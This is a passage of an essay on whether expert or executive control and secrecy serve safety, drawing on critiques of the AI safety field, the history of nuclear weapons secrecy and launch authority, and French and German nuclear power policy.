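The Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe and the French philosopher Jacques Rancière focus more on what happens to a disagreement after politicians stop airing it. In *On the Political* (2005), Mouffe argues that conflict is permanent in society, but that democratic institutions can turn enemies into adversaries, who fight hard but accept each other's right to take part. If the main parties agree on everything important, people who object have no legitimate way to fight, and the conflict returns as a struggle between identities or between good and evil. One of her examples is Austria, where the two big parties shared power for decades and Jörg Haider's far-right Freedom Party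 grew by attacking their arrangement.

Rancière argued in *Disagreement* (1995) that politics begins when people whom the existing order does not count insist on being counted as equals. Those who govern by consensus assume they have already identified every group and interest, so anyone left out appears to have no political claim. He linked this to the growth of racism in France. Once immigrants no longer had a place in public life as workers in conflict with employers, others came to see them only as outsiders.

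The Zwentendorf dispute only partly fits the theory that suppressed disagreement returns in a worse form. Agreement between the big parties did push opponents of nuclear power into the streets, but the conflict then went to a referendum and ended in a unanimous vote in parliament, which is not a worse form of disagreement. The theory is also hard to test, because a suppressed disagreement that never returns is easy to miss. It gives a reason to keep some outlet for opposition, but it can't predict which expert decisions will cause a revolt.

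The American theorist Langdon Winner's essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) distinguishes technologies that require a particular arrangement of power from those that merely suit one. His clearest example of the first kind is the atomic bomb, which its owners have to keep under a strict, centralised chain of command. If he is right, the important political decision is whether to build such a technology, because citizens will have fewer choices about how to run it afterwards. Even so, a country can keep tight control of a bomb under different rules about who may launch it.

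Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, cite Winner for the broader view that every technological system is political and needs continuing participation from the people it affects. This is a much weaker claim about each technology than the one about the bomb, because a system can involve political choices without forcing any particular form of government on its users.

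### Is AI safety too technical?

Critics make many of these arguments against AI safety, the field that tries to prevent AI systems from causing harm, including catastrophes. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025), a policy brief, responds to the International AI Safety Report, which 96 experts wrote ahead of a summit in Paris. Dobbe's main objection is that safety is a property of a whole system, including its users, managers and rules, and not of an AI model alone.

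How dangerous a system is depends partly on the people who use it. A perfectly reliable facial recognition system is dangerous if a government uses it to persecute people. An unreliable weather forecast may do no harm in aviation, because pilots can check it against current measurements and are trained for sudden changes. The International AI Safety Report defines a system as models combined with components such as interfaces and filters, and Dobbe objects that this leaves out the people who use it. People who accept the definition will tend to look for a better filter, and may not consider a ban or a training requirement.

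Dobbe also points out that the report does not explain how its risks were chosen. But it does cover jobs, market concentration and the environment, and it acknowledges the need for system safety. The criticism applies best to the report's remedies, which are mostly technical.

Khlaaf and Myers West object to AI companies setting their own limits on risk. In established safety engineering, society first decides how much risk it will tolerate, and engineers then show that a system stays within that limit. At the strictest of four common safety levels, a protective system may fail between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 of the times it is needed. But AI companies have proposed to show that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe" without saying what counts as one or what probability would be low enough. Khlaaf and Myers West conclude that developers are deciding how many deaths are acceptable,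 and that this decision belongs to the public and its representatives.

They describe the past generously when they say that American safety limits came from broad democratic deliberation among elected representatives, regulators and experts. That sounds closer to delegation than to citizens deciding, and Starr's own figure was an engineer's proposal. Still, anyone can read and dispute a published number, which is hard to do with an undefined promise.

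Khlaaf and Myers West also accuse AI safety advocates of citing an arms race and speculative dangers to speed up military adoption. This groups together people who often disagree. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) separates those who warn of an AI apocalypse and want global containment from accelerationists, who see regulation as a threat to innovation. Someone who believes a model could kill everyone has good reason to want a stricter limit than Khlaaf and Myers West do.

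### Whose catastrophe?

A more basic criticism concerns what researchers count as a catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp (2021) wrote *Democratising Risk* while working at research centres in Oxford and Cambridge that study existential risk, so they were criticising their own field. They argue that the field's most influential approach depends on three unusual beliefs: that humans becoming more than human would have great value, that morality means maximising total well-being, and that the far future should often dominate present decisions.

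These beliefs affect the definitions. In his early work, the philosopher Nick Bostrom counts a permanent failure to reach technological maturity as an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp point out that this puts a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technical progress in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. Later definitions refer to lost "potential" or "value" without specifying either. Cremer and Kemp think this is worse, because a hidden value judgement is harder for readers to reject.

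Cremer and Kemp find the same values in the field's advice. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice*, rates AI as the largest source of existential risk over the next century, yet he recommends research on making advanced AI safe rather than delaying or stopping it. Cremer and Kemp note that existential risk researchers are often more willing to halt dangerous biological research. One explanation they offer is that advanced AI is central to the future these researchers hope for, while experiments that make viruses more dangerous are not.

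Cremer and Kemp accept that holding unusual beliefs does not make researchers wrong. Most academic fields are unrepresentative of humanity, but that criticism becomes serious when researchers' advice turns into policy. Cremer and Kemp cite the field's influence on the British government and the United Nations. The 2024 version of *Democratising Risk* adds that the approach suits elites who are contributing to the danger.

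*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), from the non-profit AlgorithmWatch, argues that an organisation that works only on preventing human extinction has still chosen where money and attention should go. Such an organisation can appear to stand above politics because almost everyone opposes extinction. The paper also objects to treating superintelligence as inevitable, because the public then debates how to control it, not whether to build it.

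The arithmetic that can make this choice look compulsory depends on a disputed moral view and on a change in probability that nobody can measure. Cremer and Kemp cite a low estimate of 10^16 people who could still be born if humanity stays on Earth. On that estimate, reducing the chance of extinction by one in a billion would save ten million lives in expectation, more than almost any present-day policy could. This counts a person who is never born as a life lost, but some philosophers think extinction is bad mainly for the people who would live through it. It also requires knowing that a policy changes the probability of extinction by one in a billion.

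*What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, a 2026 essay on hostility to AI, extends the complaint to public debate. It argues that talk of catastrophe pushes aside conflicts over water, electricity, labour and data, and gives industry insiders authority because they claim to understand the danger. It is plausible that insiders gain authority whenever a company holds the main evidence. It is less certain that the other conflicts get pushed aside, since people can worry about a data centre's water supply and about losing control of AI at the same time. Loi and colleagues take long-term risks seriously, but object to letting them override everything else.

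### More participation, or better officials?

Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes the demand that more people take part directly in more decisions about AI. He argues that such participation meets no real need for legitimacy, duplicates existing government, and creates injustices by using a lot of resources. He also argues that it has moral blind spots and is the wrong response to the injustices that lead people to ask for it. He would rather democratise the agencies and officials who already carry out collective decisions.

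A public consultation on plan B would take up several of a resident's evenings, while the company could send paid staff to every meeting. An agency with a duty to protect the town might therefore serve it better than an open invitation to take part. Dahl could accept this, as long as the public kept the power to change the agency.

The claim that participation is redundant holds only if a public body already has authority over the decision. When a company can deploy a model without a permit, there may be no official decision to make more democratic.

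In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) reply to eight sceptical arguments that they consider plausible but mistaken. They also say that people still disagree about what democratising AI means. Technology companies often use the term to mean giving more people access to AI. An essay on New Global Politics objects that democracy is about making collective decisions on fair and equal terms, which access alone does not provide. For example, people can use a model without having had a say in whether it was released.

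### People without a vote

Elections leave out many of the people a catastrophe would harm. The blog post *Why the Struggle for Safe AI Must Be Political* attributes to Dahl the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have an equal chance to take part in it, and says that AI affects virtually everyone in the world. If so, an American election excludes most of the people affected.

If the town in plan B lies just across a border, the expected death toll is still ten a year, but no voter bears any of the risk, so an elected politician has less reason to refuse. An independent regulator with a duty to count foreign deaths equally might do better. Foreigners can at least protest or ask their own government to object, as Austrians did when they marched against a planned Swiss reactor.

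Future people cannot do even that. If the disaster could happen only after 2100, today's voters would get all the benefits of plan B and might never meet anyone it could kill. This is one of the best arguments for putting some decisions beyond the reach of the next election. Loi and colleagues agree that future people matter but reject the calculations that often accompany the idea.

However, a guardian for future people is the least accountable kind, since nobody from 2100 can complain or choose a replacement. Mill's warning applies fully to future people, so they need someone to speak for them, but it is much less clear that self-appointed representatives should be able to overrule the living. An official could be allowed to publish objections and delay a decision, but not to make it.

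### If catastrophe would end democracy anyway

Supporters of expert control can also defend it on democratic grounds. A catastrophe could kill citizens or leave their society unable to hold elections, so people who value self-government have a reason to accept limits on it that prevent such a catastrophe. Ord makes a related argument for dealing with existential risks first, because once humanity is safe, "we will have time to think" about what future we want.

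Cremer and Kemp ask who "we" are. Some difficult choices come before the period of safety, because people must first agree on which futures are bad enough to prevent. Cremer and Kemp also worry that the field's ideas lend themselves to securitisation, which means treating an issue as a security threat that justifies exceptional measures. For example, Bostrom has discussed extreme, ubiquitous surveillance as a way to stop anyone from using a technology that could destroy civilisation, but an authoritarian government could take over such a system.

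The risk that an emergency body makes its powers permanent should be weighed together with the risk of catastrophe. Suppose the yearly risk of catastrophe is 0.2 per cent under ordinary democratic government and 0.1 per cent under an emergency body, but the body has a 0.5 per cent chance each year of making its powers permanent. Over 50 years, the chance of avoiding both catastrophe and permanent rule under the emergency body is about 74 per cent, while the chance of avoiding catastrophe under ordinary government is about 90 per cent.

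With these invented figures, the emergency body protects self-government only if its chance of becoming permanent is below about 0.1 per cent a year, which is roughly how much it cuts the yearly risk of catastrophe. Someone who cares only about survival would choose it whatever that chance, because it raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe for 50 years from 90 to 95 per cent.

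## Did secrecy and executive control make nuclear weapons safer?

The American president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons is probably the closest thing any democracy has to a permanent emergency power. Its defenders argue that an attack would leave no time for anyone else to decide. Defenders of nuclear secrecy argue that an enemy can read anything the public can read. In both cases citizens give up some control in exchange for safety, and eight decades of history provide some evidence of how much safer this has made them.

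### Szilard's moratorium

Physicists with no official power were the first to try to keep nuclear science secret. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee, had been thinking since 1933 about chain reactions, in which each splitting nucleus releases neutrons that split others. In 1935 he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the version he had in mind.

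In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, heard that uranium nuclei could split. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on fission quiet, and Fermi replied "Nuts!" Weart's 1976 history of the episode, *Scientists with a secret*, quotes Szilard's later account, in which both men wanted to be conservative. Fermi took that to mean playing down an unlikely danger, while Szilard thought they should assume the danger was real and take precautions.

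By March, Fermi and Szilard's group at Columbia and Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris had each found that fission releases neutrons. Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, again pressed Fermi to keep the results secret. Fermi hated the idea, but he reasoned that this was a democracy and accepted their two-to-one majority.

Under Szilard's plan, physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who had discovered what, but editors would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. British physicists agreed, but Joliot refused. He believed in open science and doubted that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact that seemed to come from two refugees. A rival who published first might also get the credit and the research money. On 22 April his team published an estimate of the number of neutrons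 per fission, which prompted scientists in Britain and Germany, and possibly the Soviet Union, to alert their governments.

The physicists succeeded a year later, as France was collapsing and the US government was still unwilling to censor anyone. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, persuaded journal editors to send fission papers to a committee of scientists before publication. Fermi had already reluctantly agreed to hold back a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. The measurement meant that graphite, a plentiful form of carbon, could slow the neutrons in a reactor. German scientists measured the same quantity, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of.

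This is the best evidence that nuclear secrecy reduced a danger, though secrecy may not have decided the outcome. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, describes a fragmented German effort whose leading physicist, Werner Heisenberg, asked for very little money. The secrecy also misled allies such as the British, who, Weart notes, continued to regard carbon as an unlikely choice.

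Secrecy itself revealed the existence of a secret project to the Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov. He noticed that American journals had stopped publishing new papers on nuclear physics, correctly concluded that there was such a project, and wrote to Stalin in April 1942. Rudolf Peierls, reviewing Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books, thought it unclear whether the letter alone would have made a difference. Soviet spies had already obtained a British report concluding that a bomb was feasible.

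Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet project, read that report in late 1942. Most senior American officials did not learn the purpose of their country's project until the bomb fell on Hiroshima in August 1945. Secrecy had hidden work on the bomb from Congress more effectively than from Stalin.

Secrecy also created hazards inside the project. The Army allowed people to know only what their jobs required. According to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, this rule delayed the work at least once and allegedly almost led to an accidental chain reaction at a uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

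### Born secret

After the war, Congress had to decide how much nuclear information to keep secret. Senator Brien McMahon's first bill, from December 1945, would have left basic nuclear science open and restricted only the related technical information. Legislators found it hard to separate the two. Early in 1946, news broke that Soviet spies had been seeking atomic secrets in the United States and Canada. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which became law that August, restricted almost all nuclear information.

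Congress defined "restricted data" as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material that fuels them, or using that material to generate power. Anyone who passed it on in order to injure the United States could face execution. People came to call such information "born secret" because it falls under the law as soon as it exists, before any official has looked at it. The rule also covers private citizens, so someone who works out a bomb design on their own already holds restricted data, and the government can only decide whether to release it.

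In the late 1970s Howard Morland, a journalist without a security clearance, tested nuclear secrecy by working out how a hydrogen bomb works and writing about it for the magazine *The Progressive*. The government went to court to stop publication but eventually dropped the case. *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, in Physics Today, casts doubt on whether Morland's discovery was still a secret if an outsider could make it, and adds that the government may have confirmed his drawings were right by trying to suppress them.

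The Act did strengthen civilian control in other ways. It transferred the bomb from the Army to an Atomic Energy Commission of five civilians, whom the Senate had to confirm. Congress also created its own atomic energy committee to supervise the work. But voters could not judge what either body did. Robert Dahl, the critic of guardianship, was already writing in 1953 that secrecy had concentrated decisions of enormous importance "in the hands of a few people", according to Arms Control Wonk's *The Well-Read Wonk on Democracy & the Bomb* (2016).

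In early 1946 the State Department published an alternative plan, in which an international authority would physically control uranium and other materials instead of relying on secrecy. *Liminal 1946* (2013), a post on the historian Alex Wellerstein's blog Restricted Data, compares the plan to a version of today's Non-Proliferation Treaty with no exceptions for countries that already have weapons. Stalin suspected that international control was a way to make the American monopoly permanent, and the plan was never adopted.

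### One person's decision

Executive control began partly as a restraint. President Truman ordered a halt to atomic bombing the day after Nagasaki, then mostly refused the armed forces' repeated requests for physical custody of the weapons. He suspected that they would treat the bomb as an ordinary weapon even though, in his words, it killed "women and children and unarmed people" (The President and the Bomb, *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*). The military never held more than nine complete weapons during his presidency, and none before 1951.

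Wellerstein argues in a recent book that Truman's policy helped prevent the use of nuclear weapons and establish a norm against it, according to a review by the Society for U.S. Intellectual History. If so, executive control made these weapons safer. But Truman was keeping the bomb from generals, not from Congress or the voters. He also shared control in practice, because he could order the bombs' use but a civilian agency held most of them.

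Later presidents gave the military custody of the weapons, which removed that check. Eisenhower also authorised some commanders to launch if they could not reach him. Today the president has less than ten minutes to decide on a response to an incoming attack and needs nobody's agreement, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) explains. Former energy secretary Ernest Moniz and former senator Sam Nunn complain in a Nuclear Threat Initiative statement that the procedures favour "speed over consultation and deliberation".

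Executive control of nuclear weapons worked under Truman because he was cautious, but it gives the same power to a reckless successor. In 1974, during the impeachment proceedings against him, Richard Nixon boasted that he could pick up a telephone and tens of millions of people would be dead in 25 minutes.

### Which limits come from the bomb itself?

In a 2025 article, Sterre van Buuren asks how much secrecy and executive control nuclear weapons make unavoidable. Van Buuren assumes, for the sake of argument, that deterrence prevents some attacks and is worth the risk of accidents, then argues against the case for one-person control step by step.

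1. Only retaliation is urgent. No missile is on its way when a country considers striking first. American planners estimated in 1985 that they would have two or three days to decide on nuclear use after a Soviet attack on Europe.
2. Retaliation may have no military use. By a 1954 estimate, ten large hydrogen bombs would have destroyed Britain, which would have left nothing for a counterattack to protect. A large country might save people by destroying the enemy's remaining missiles.
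3. Retaliation may still matter for deterrence, because an enemy that expects it has a reason not to attack. But an enemy might also hold back if retaliation were merely possible.
4. Even a country that insists on certain retaliation need not always hurry. Its submarines should survive an attack and could fire weeks later. India plans for delayed retaliation.
5. The remaining problem is that an attack on the capital might kill everyone with authority to give the order.

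Governments can prepare for this last possibility by giving somebody else the authority in advance. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister, and France appears to have a secret deputy somewhere in the provinces. But voters cannot hold a secret deputy to account or judge orders they cannot read. Allowing only an elected leader to decide is meant to keep the decision democratic, but she would have to decide alone, because there is no time to consult anyone before the missiles land.

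Secrecy about intentions also makes it harder for voters to choose a nuclear policy. Suppose 60 per cent of voters want to keep nuclear weapons as a deterrent but never want anyone to fire them. A candidate who campaigned on that policy would reveal to the enemy that the threat was empty, so it would no longer deter. She could carry out the policy if she kept her intentions secret, but voters couldn't then tell her apart from a candidate who meant the threat, so the majority couldn't reliably vote for what it wanted.

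If the mere existence of an arsenal frightens enemies enough, the government could avoid the problem by promising its citizens never to fire first or in revenge. But the public would have to believe the promise while trusting the enemy not to believe it, which van Buuren compares to doublethink.

Three other limits remain whatever strategy a country adopts:

| Limit on citizens' control | Where it comes from | What might loosen it |
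|---|---|---|
| One person decides on a launch | A strategy of fast, certain retaliation | Wider consultation on first strikes; delayed retaliation |
| Voters cannot learn what leaders intend | A belief that threats must sound sincere | Relying on the arsenal's existence |
| Officials hide costs, accidents and past decisions | Strategy, and a wish to avoid scrutiny | Keeping only technical details secret |
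| Citizens cannot stop a war by refusing to fight | The weapons' speed, and how few people it takes to fire them | Disarmament |
| Institutions may not survive to punish a bad decision | The weapons' destructiveness | Disarmament |
| Foreigners have no say | The weapons' global reach | Disarmament, or a world government |

The point about foreigners may apply too broadly. Interest rates and coal plants also affect people abroad, so by this standard hardly any important national policy is democratic. The point is stronger when the effect could be death. In a shorter essay, *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons*, van Buuren calculates that if every American and every Russian voted on a nuclear war, only about 6 per cent of humanity would have a say.

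The point about first strikes is more useful for policy, because more democratic control could also reduce the danger. An enraged president who wanted to start a nuclear war would have to persuade somebody else. An open debate might provoke the enemy to attack first, so van Buuren suggests including a small group of discreet legislators or judges in the decision.

### Scarry's constitutional objection

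Elaine Scarry, a Harvard professor who wrote *Thermonuclear Monarchy*, thinks that such repairs are not enough. She argues in Harvard Magazine's *Nuclear weapons are incompatible with the U.S. constitution and democracy* that the US Constitution limits war in two ways: Congress has to declare it, and large numbers of citizens have to be willing to fight it. About 250,000 soldiers deserted the Confederate army during the Civil War, for example, which Scarry considers a big reason for the South's defeat. A missile can be launched without a declaration of war or an army. She also points out that Congress has not formally declared war since the invention of atomic weapons.

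Scarry is right that a nuclear launch bypasses both brakes, Congress and the public. It is less clear that the bomb caused Congress to lose its role in other wars. Legislators had days or months to vote on Korea and Vietnam, and nuclear weapons did not prevent them from declaring war. Her faith in the public as a brake is also questionable, because survey experiments have found that many Americans would approve of a nuclear strike in some circumstances.

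Scarry's complaint about secrecy is harder to answer. The magazine lists nine times when presidents from Eisenhower to Nixon reportedly considered using nuclear weapons or came close to it. The public knew only about the Cuban missile crisis at the time and learned of the others 30 or 40 years later. Scarry proposes that the president report each year how often the government has considered a nuclear option. A report after a crisis would reveal little about how to build or destroy a weapon, although on van Buuren's account it might weaken future bluffs.

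### What secrecy hid

Some nuclear secrets had little to do with stopping an enemy. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. The public knew about the crash, but officials insisted there had been no danger of a nuclear explosion. In a 1969 document, Parker Jones, a safety engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, concluded that one simple low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. The document became public only in 2013, after the journalist Eric Schlosser obtained it.

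Van Buuren cites research showing that American officials also denied other accidents and greatly understated what the arsenal cost. In *Atomic Audit* (1998), Stephen Schwartz and colleagues later estimated that it cost about $5.5 trillion from 1940 to 1996, in 1996 dollars. In French Polynesia, secrecy around nuclear tests helped the government expose thousands of civilians to dangerous radiation.

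The human radiation experiments are the clearest case of officials using secrecy to protect themselves. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working with the American bomb programme injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium and told hardly any of them what it was. The doctors wanted to learn how the body excretes plutonium so that they could protect the workers who handled it. The patients therefore bore the risks of safety research meant to benefit other people.

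In April 1947 an Atomic Energy Commission memorandum instructed staff to classify documents about human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". Neither reason concerned national security. In 1993 the journalist Eileen Welsome identified several patients from such experiments, and President Clinton then appointed the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments. In its 1995 report, the committee identified nearly 4,000 experiments that federal agencies had sponsored between 1944 and 1974. Most involved small doses that probably did no harm. The committee also found that officials had kept information from the public to avoid embarrassment and legal liability.

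American nuclear documents take an average of 57 years to become public, according to research that van Buuren cites. A voter who was 20 when an official made a decision would be 77 before she could read about it, and it would almost certainly be too late to hold the official accountable. Such secrecy can also make accidents more likely, because engineers and crews cannot learn from near misses they never hear about.

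### When the public pushed back

Fallout was harder to hide. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific showered radioactive ash on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and all 23 crew members developed radiation sickness. Over the next few years the chemist Linus Pauling collected signatures against testing from thousands of scientists, and researchers in St Louis asked parents for baby teeth to measure the radioactive strontium in them. In November 1961 tens of thousands of American women joined a one-day protest by a new group, Women Strike for Peace.

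The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed in 1963 to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, later gave the protesters and Pauling more credit than arms control officials for moving the president. But the Cuban missile crisis had frightened the American and Soviet governments the year before, and both had just finished large series of tests. A ban on atmospheric tests also needed no inspectors, because other countries could detect the explosions from a distance. Historians can show that Kennedy's advisers worried about public opinion, but they cannot tell whether the treaty would have been signed without the protests.

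The treaty almost certainly reduced people's exposure to fallout. Its effect on the risk of war is much less certain, because testing moved underground and the United States conducted more tests after the treaty than before it. Public interest also faded once there was no fallout to measure in children's teeth, so a treaty that public pressure had helped to bring about partly took the arms race back out of politics.

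In the early 1980s the nuclear freeze movement asked both superpowers to stop testing, building and deploying new nuclear weapons. About a million people demonstrated in New York in June 1982. That November, voters approved freeze referendums in eight of the nine states that held them. President Reagan opposed a freeze and won re-election easily in 1984. Yet his language about nuclear war softened, and in 1987 he and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty eliminating a whole class of missiles.

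Lawrence Wittner argues in *The Struggle Against the Bomb*, his three-volume history of the disarmament movement, that protest did much to restrain governments. Other historians give more weight to Gorbachev's reforms, the state of the Soviet economy or Reagan's own dislike of nuclear weapons. Protest plausibly made an agreement more attractive to Western leaders, but it does not explain why a Soviet leader was willing to sign one. The freeze never became policy. In the Netherlands, the largest protests in the country's history did not stop the secret replacement of American nuclear weapons stored there.

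### Does the record since 1945 vindicate secrecy?

Defenders of secrecy can point out that only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and the history of Soviet espionage partly supports their case. In Holloway's account, which the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) summarises, the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union information that included a sketch of the American bomb and the method of detonating it. Holloway thinks the Soviet project would have gone more slowly without such help. If so, the secrets that nobody stole probably slowed other countries down.

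But the delay may not have been long. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after Stalin ordered a crash programme. Holloway found no evidence that spies helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, yet Soviet scientists tested a modern version in 1955, three years after the first American one.

Getting uranium seems to have been at least as great an obstacle to the Soviet project as secrecy. Soviet investigators found about 100 tons of uranium oxide in Germany at the end of the war, and Kurchatov said it saved a year in building the first reactor. By 1951 the project occupied more than 600,000 people, many of them miners. This supports the idea of controlling nuclear materials, which was the basis of the State Department's 1946 plan.

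The other defence, that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki, is weaker evidence than it sounds. If the chance of nuclear use had been 1 per cent every year, the chance of getting through 81 years without it would still have been about 44 per cent. At 0.1 per cent a year, that chance would have been 92 per cent. The record makes very high risks unlikely, but it is little help in telling a 1 per cent annual risk from a 0.1 per cent one.

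The historical record also does not show that executive control made nuclear weapons safer. Every nuclear-armed state on which researchers have information leaves the decision to use them to the executive, so researchers cannot compare these states with one that has a different system. False alarms have also come close to triggering a nuclear war several times. Luck helped to prevent disaster, as did people who disobeyed orders, and their disobedience does not support concentrating the power to give orders.

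### How much carries over to AI?

Writers on AI governance often use nuclear history, though more for lessons about arms races than about democracy. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) studied the failed attempts at international control between 1944 and 1951. They conclude that secrecy is likely to play an important and perhaps harmful role with other powerful technologies. They also think the public can push governments towards cooperation but may be poorly informed and easy to manipulate. In *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?*, Maas (2019) finds that norms can slow the spread of weapons and that organised experts can help bring about arms control. Maas also warns that complex military AI systems will remain prone to accidents even when a human is nominally in charge.

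Szilard's experience may be relevant to researchers who want to withhold dangerous AI results. AI research involves far more people than worked in the few laboratories he had to persuade, and a company that suddenly stops publishing can alert its rivals, as the disappearance of fission papers alerted Flerov.

The comparison with AI is weaker for physical control. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which are difficult to make, whereas anyone who obtains the file containing a trained AI model can copy it. The closest equivalent to uranium is the supply of advanced chips needed to train and run the largest models. But officials can overestimate how scarce a material is. In December 1945 General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, claimed that the United States controlled about 90 per cent of the world's uranium and thorium supplies. Soviet prospectors later found as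 much uranium as they needed.

Nuclear weapons and AI also differ in who owns them. The 1946 Act made the government the owner of all the country's bomb material, while private companies build most frontier AI models and sell access to them for ordinary work. A law that treated everything about AI as born secret would hide information that customers, workers and outside safety researchers need.

The argument for sole launch authority applies least well to AI. It depends on having only a few minutes to respond after detecting a missile, and decisions about whether to train or release a model have no such deadline. An AI system already causing serious harm might need a response within minutes, but a legislature could agree in advance on who may shut it down.

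## What happened when countries put nuclear power in or out of politics?

A government that wants to build reactors has years to consult its citizens, unlike a president who has minutes to respond to incoming missiles. France, Germany and Japan used that time differently. The French government launched the fastest reactor-building programme in history with little public debate. German parties fought over nuclear power for decades before the country closed all its plants. In Japan, ministries and power companies largely kept decisions about nuclear power to themselves until three reactors melted down at Fukushima in 2011.

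### France: an answer by noon

When oil prices soared in late 1973, France relied on imported oil for 70 per cent of its energy needs. One Saturday morning that December, an official asked Marcel Boiteux, the head of the state electricity company EDF, to say by noon how many reactors EDF needed and how many it could build. Boiteux answered six or seven a year at most, assuming the official would use the figure to bargain and end up with about four. Dominique Voynet, a former Green environment minister, retold this story from Boiteux's memoirs at a parliamentary hearing (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 39*, 2023). By her account, the plan that Prime Minister Pierre Messmer announced in March 1974 called for six or seven a year.

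In November 1974, the French parliament's finance committee unanimously approved a large nuclear programme in principle, but pointed out that nobody had consulted parliament. *Le rôle de l'État dans l'élaboration des choix énergétiques* (Turpin, 1983) describes many later debates but no overall vote on energy until October 1981, after the Socialist François Mitterrand had become president. In opposition, Mitterrand had proposed a moratorium and a referendum. His government instead made the vote a question of confidence, so Socialists who disliked nuclear power had to back the programme or vote against their own ministers. The government won by 331 to 67. Turpin suspects that even the ministers had less power than they appeared to, because experts at EDF and other energy companies did much of the real decision-making.

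A free vote in France in 1974 might have gone the same way. The Paris School of Economics paper *How did France revolutionise its energy mix in the 1970s?* describes a consensus on nuclear power that included the National Assembly. Communists opposed nuclear power in many other countries, but in France some of their supporters worked in the industry.

Opponents outside parliament had few ways to intervene. Works in Progress' *Liberté, égalité, radioactivité* (2025), an admiring history of the programme, says that EDF and government experts set safety standards in near-total secrecy. Until 1979 EDF did not have to assess the environmental impact of individual sites. In 1975 the town of Flamanville held a local vote. Papers Past's *Plea for Moratorium*, a press report from that year, noted that the prefect, who represents the state, banned the word "referendum". Residents voted yes after councillors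 promised lower taxes and free electricity. Golfech voted no two months later but still got a plant after EDF agreed to pay the region 10 million francs a year during construction.

Protest had some effect in France. Mangeon and Roger, in *A New Nuclear Plan for France?*, describe demonstrations of tens of thousands of people, including one at Creys-Malville in 1977 where a protester died. The government gave up planned sites at Plogoff and Le Pellerin but continued its nuclear programme.

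The number of French reactors in service rose from 15 to 55 during the 1980s, and a typical one took about six years to build. This greatly reduced emissions from electricity. The French grid operator, RTE, estimates that each kilowatt-hour produced 400 to 500 grams of carbon dioxide until the late 1970s, less than 100 grams in 1990, and 19.6 grams in 2025, when the European average was 175. The planners deserve only limited credit for this, because their aim was to make France less dependent on foreign energy. They also overestimated demand. In 1973 official forecasters expected France to use 400 terawatt-hours of electricity in 1985, but it used 303, according to figures that Global Chance published. Companies in some other countries cancelled reactors as demand slowed, but EDF didn't cancel any orders.

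France has never had an accident on the scale of Fukushima. Its two worst, at Saint-Laurent-des-Eaux in 1969 and 1980, involved an older type of reactor than those in the Messmer plan, according to *Nuclear accidents and developments in nuclear safety and radiation protection* (2023), a history by the French regulator, ASN. In 1999 a storm flooded part of the Blayais plant and forced three of its four reactors to shut down.

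Oversight was weak while the reactors were being built. The inspectors worked inside the industry ministry, and the regulator became fully independent only in 2006. Mangeon and Roger say that officials with close ties to the industry accepted "minor flaws", such as corrosion, that they would reject today. Voynet, a minister who shared responsibility for nuclear safety in 1998 and 1999, testified that EDF shut down its reactors one after another in those years to replace cracked pipes. She said she learned of this only long after leaving office. If she is right, the problem was kept secret from her as well as from the public.

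The old way of making decisions has partly survived. In a 2025 committee session at the Assemblée nationale, members regretted that they had no full energy bill to debate. In February 2026 Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu presented a new energy plan, which the government adopted by decree. It confirmed six new reactors and left eight more under study, and Lecornu linked it directly to Messmer's plan (Institut Avant-garde, 2026).

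### Germany: forty years of argument

West German opponents of nuclear power could use the courts, the state governments and eventually their own party. In 1975 local farmers, winegrowers and students occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, near the French border, and the utility never built the reactor. The Greens entered the federal parliament in 1983. The Social Democrats turned against nuclear power after the 1986 Chernobyl accident, and in 2000 the two parties, by then governing together, agreed with the utilities to phase it out.

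Chancellor Angela Merkel's centre-right coalition reversed course in 2010 and extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years. The Fukushima accident happened a few months later. Within days, Merkel suspended the extension and ordered the oldest reactors offline. This was two weeks before an important state election in Baden-Württemberg, where her party still lost power to the Greens.

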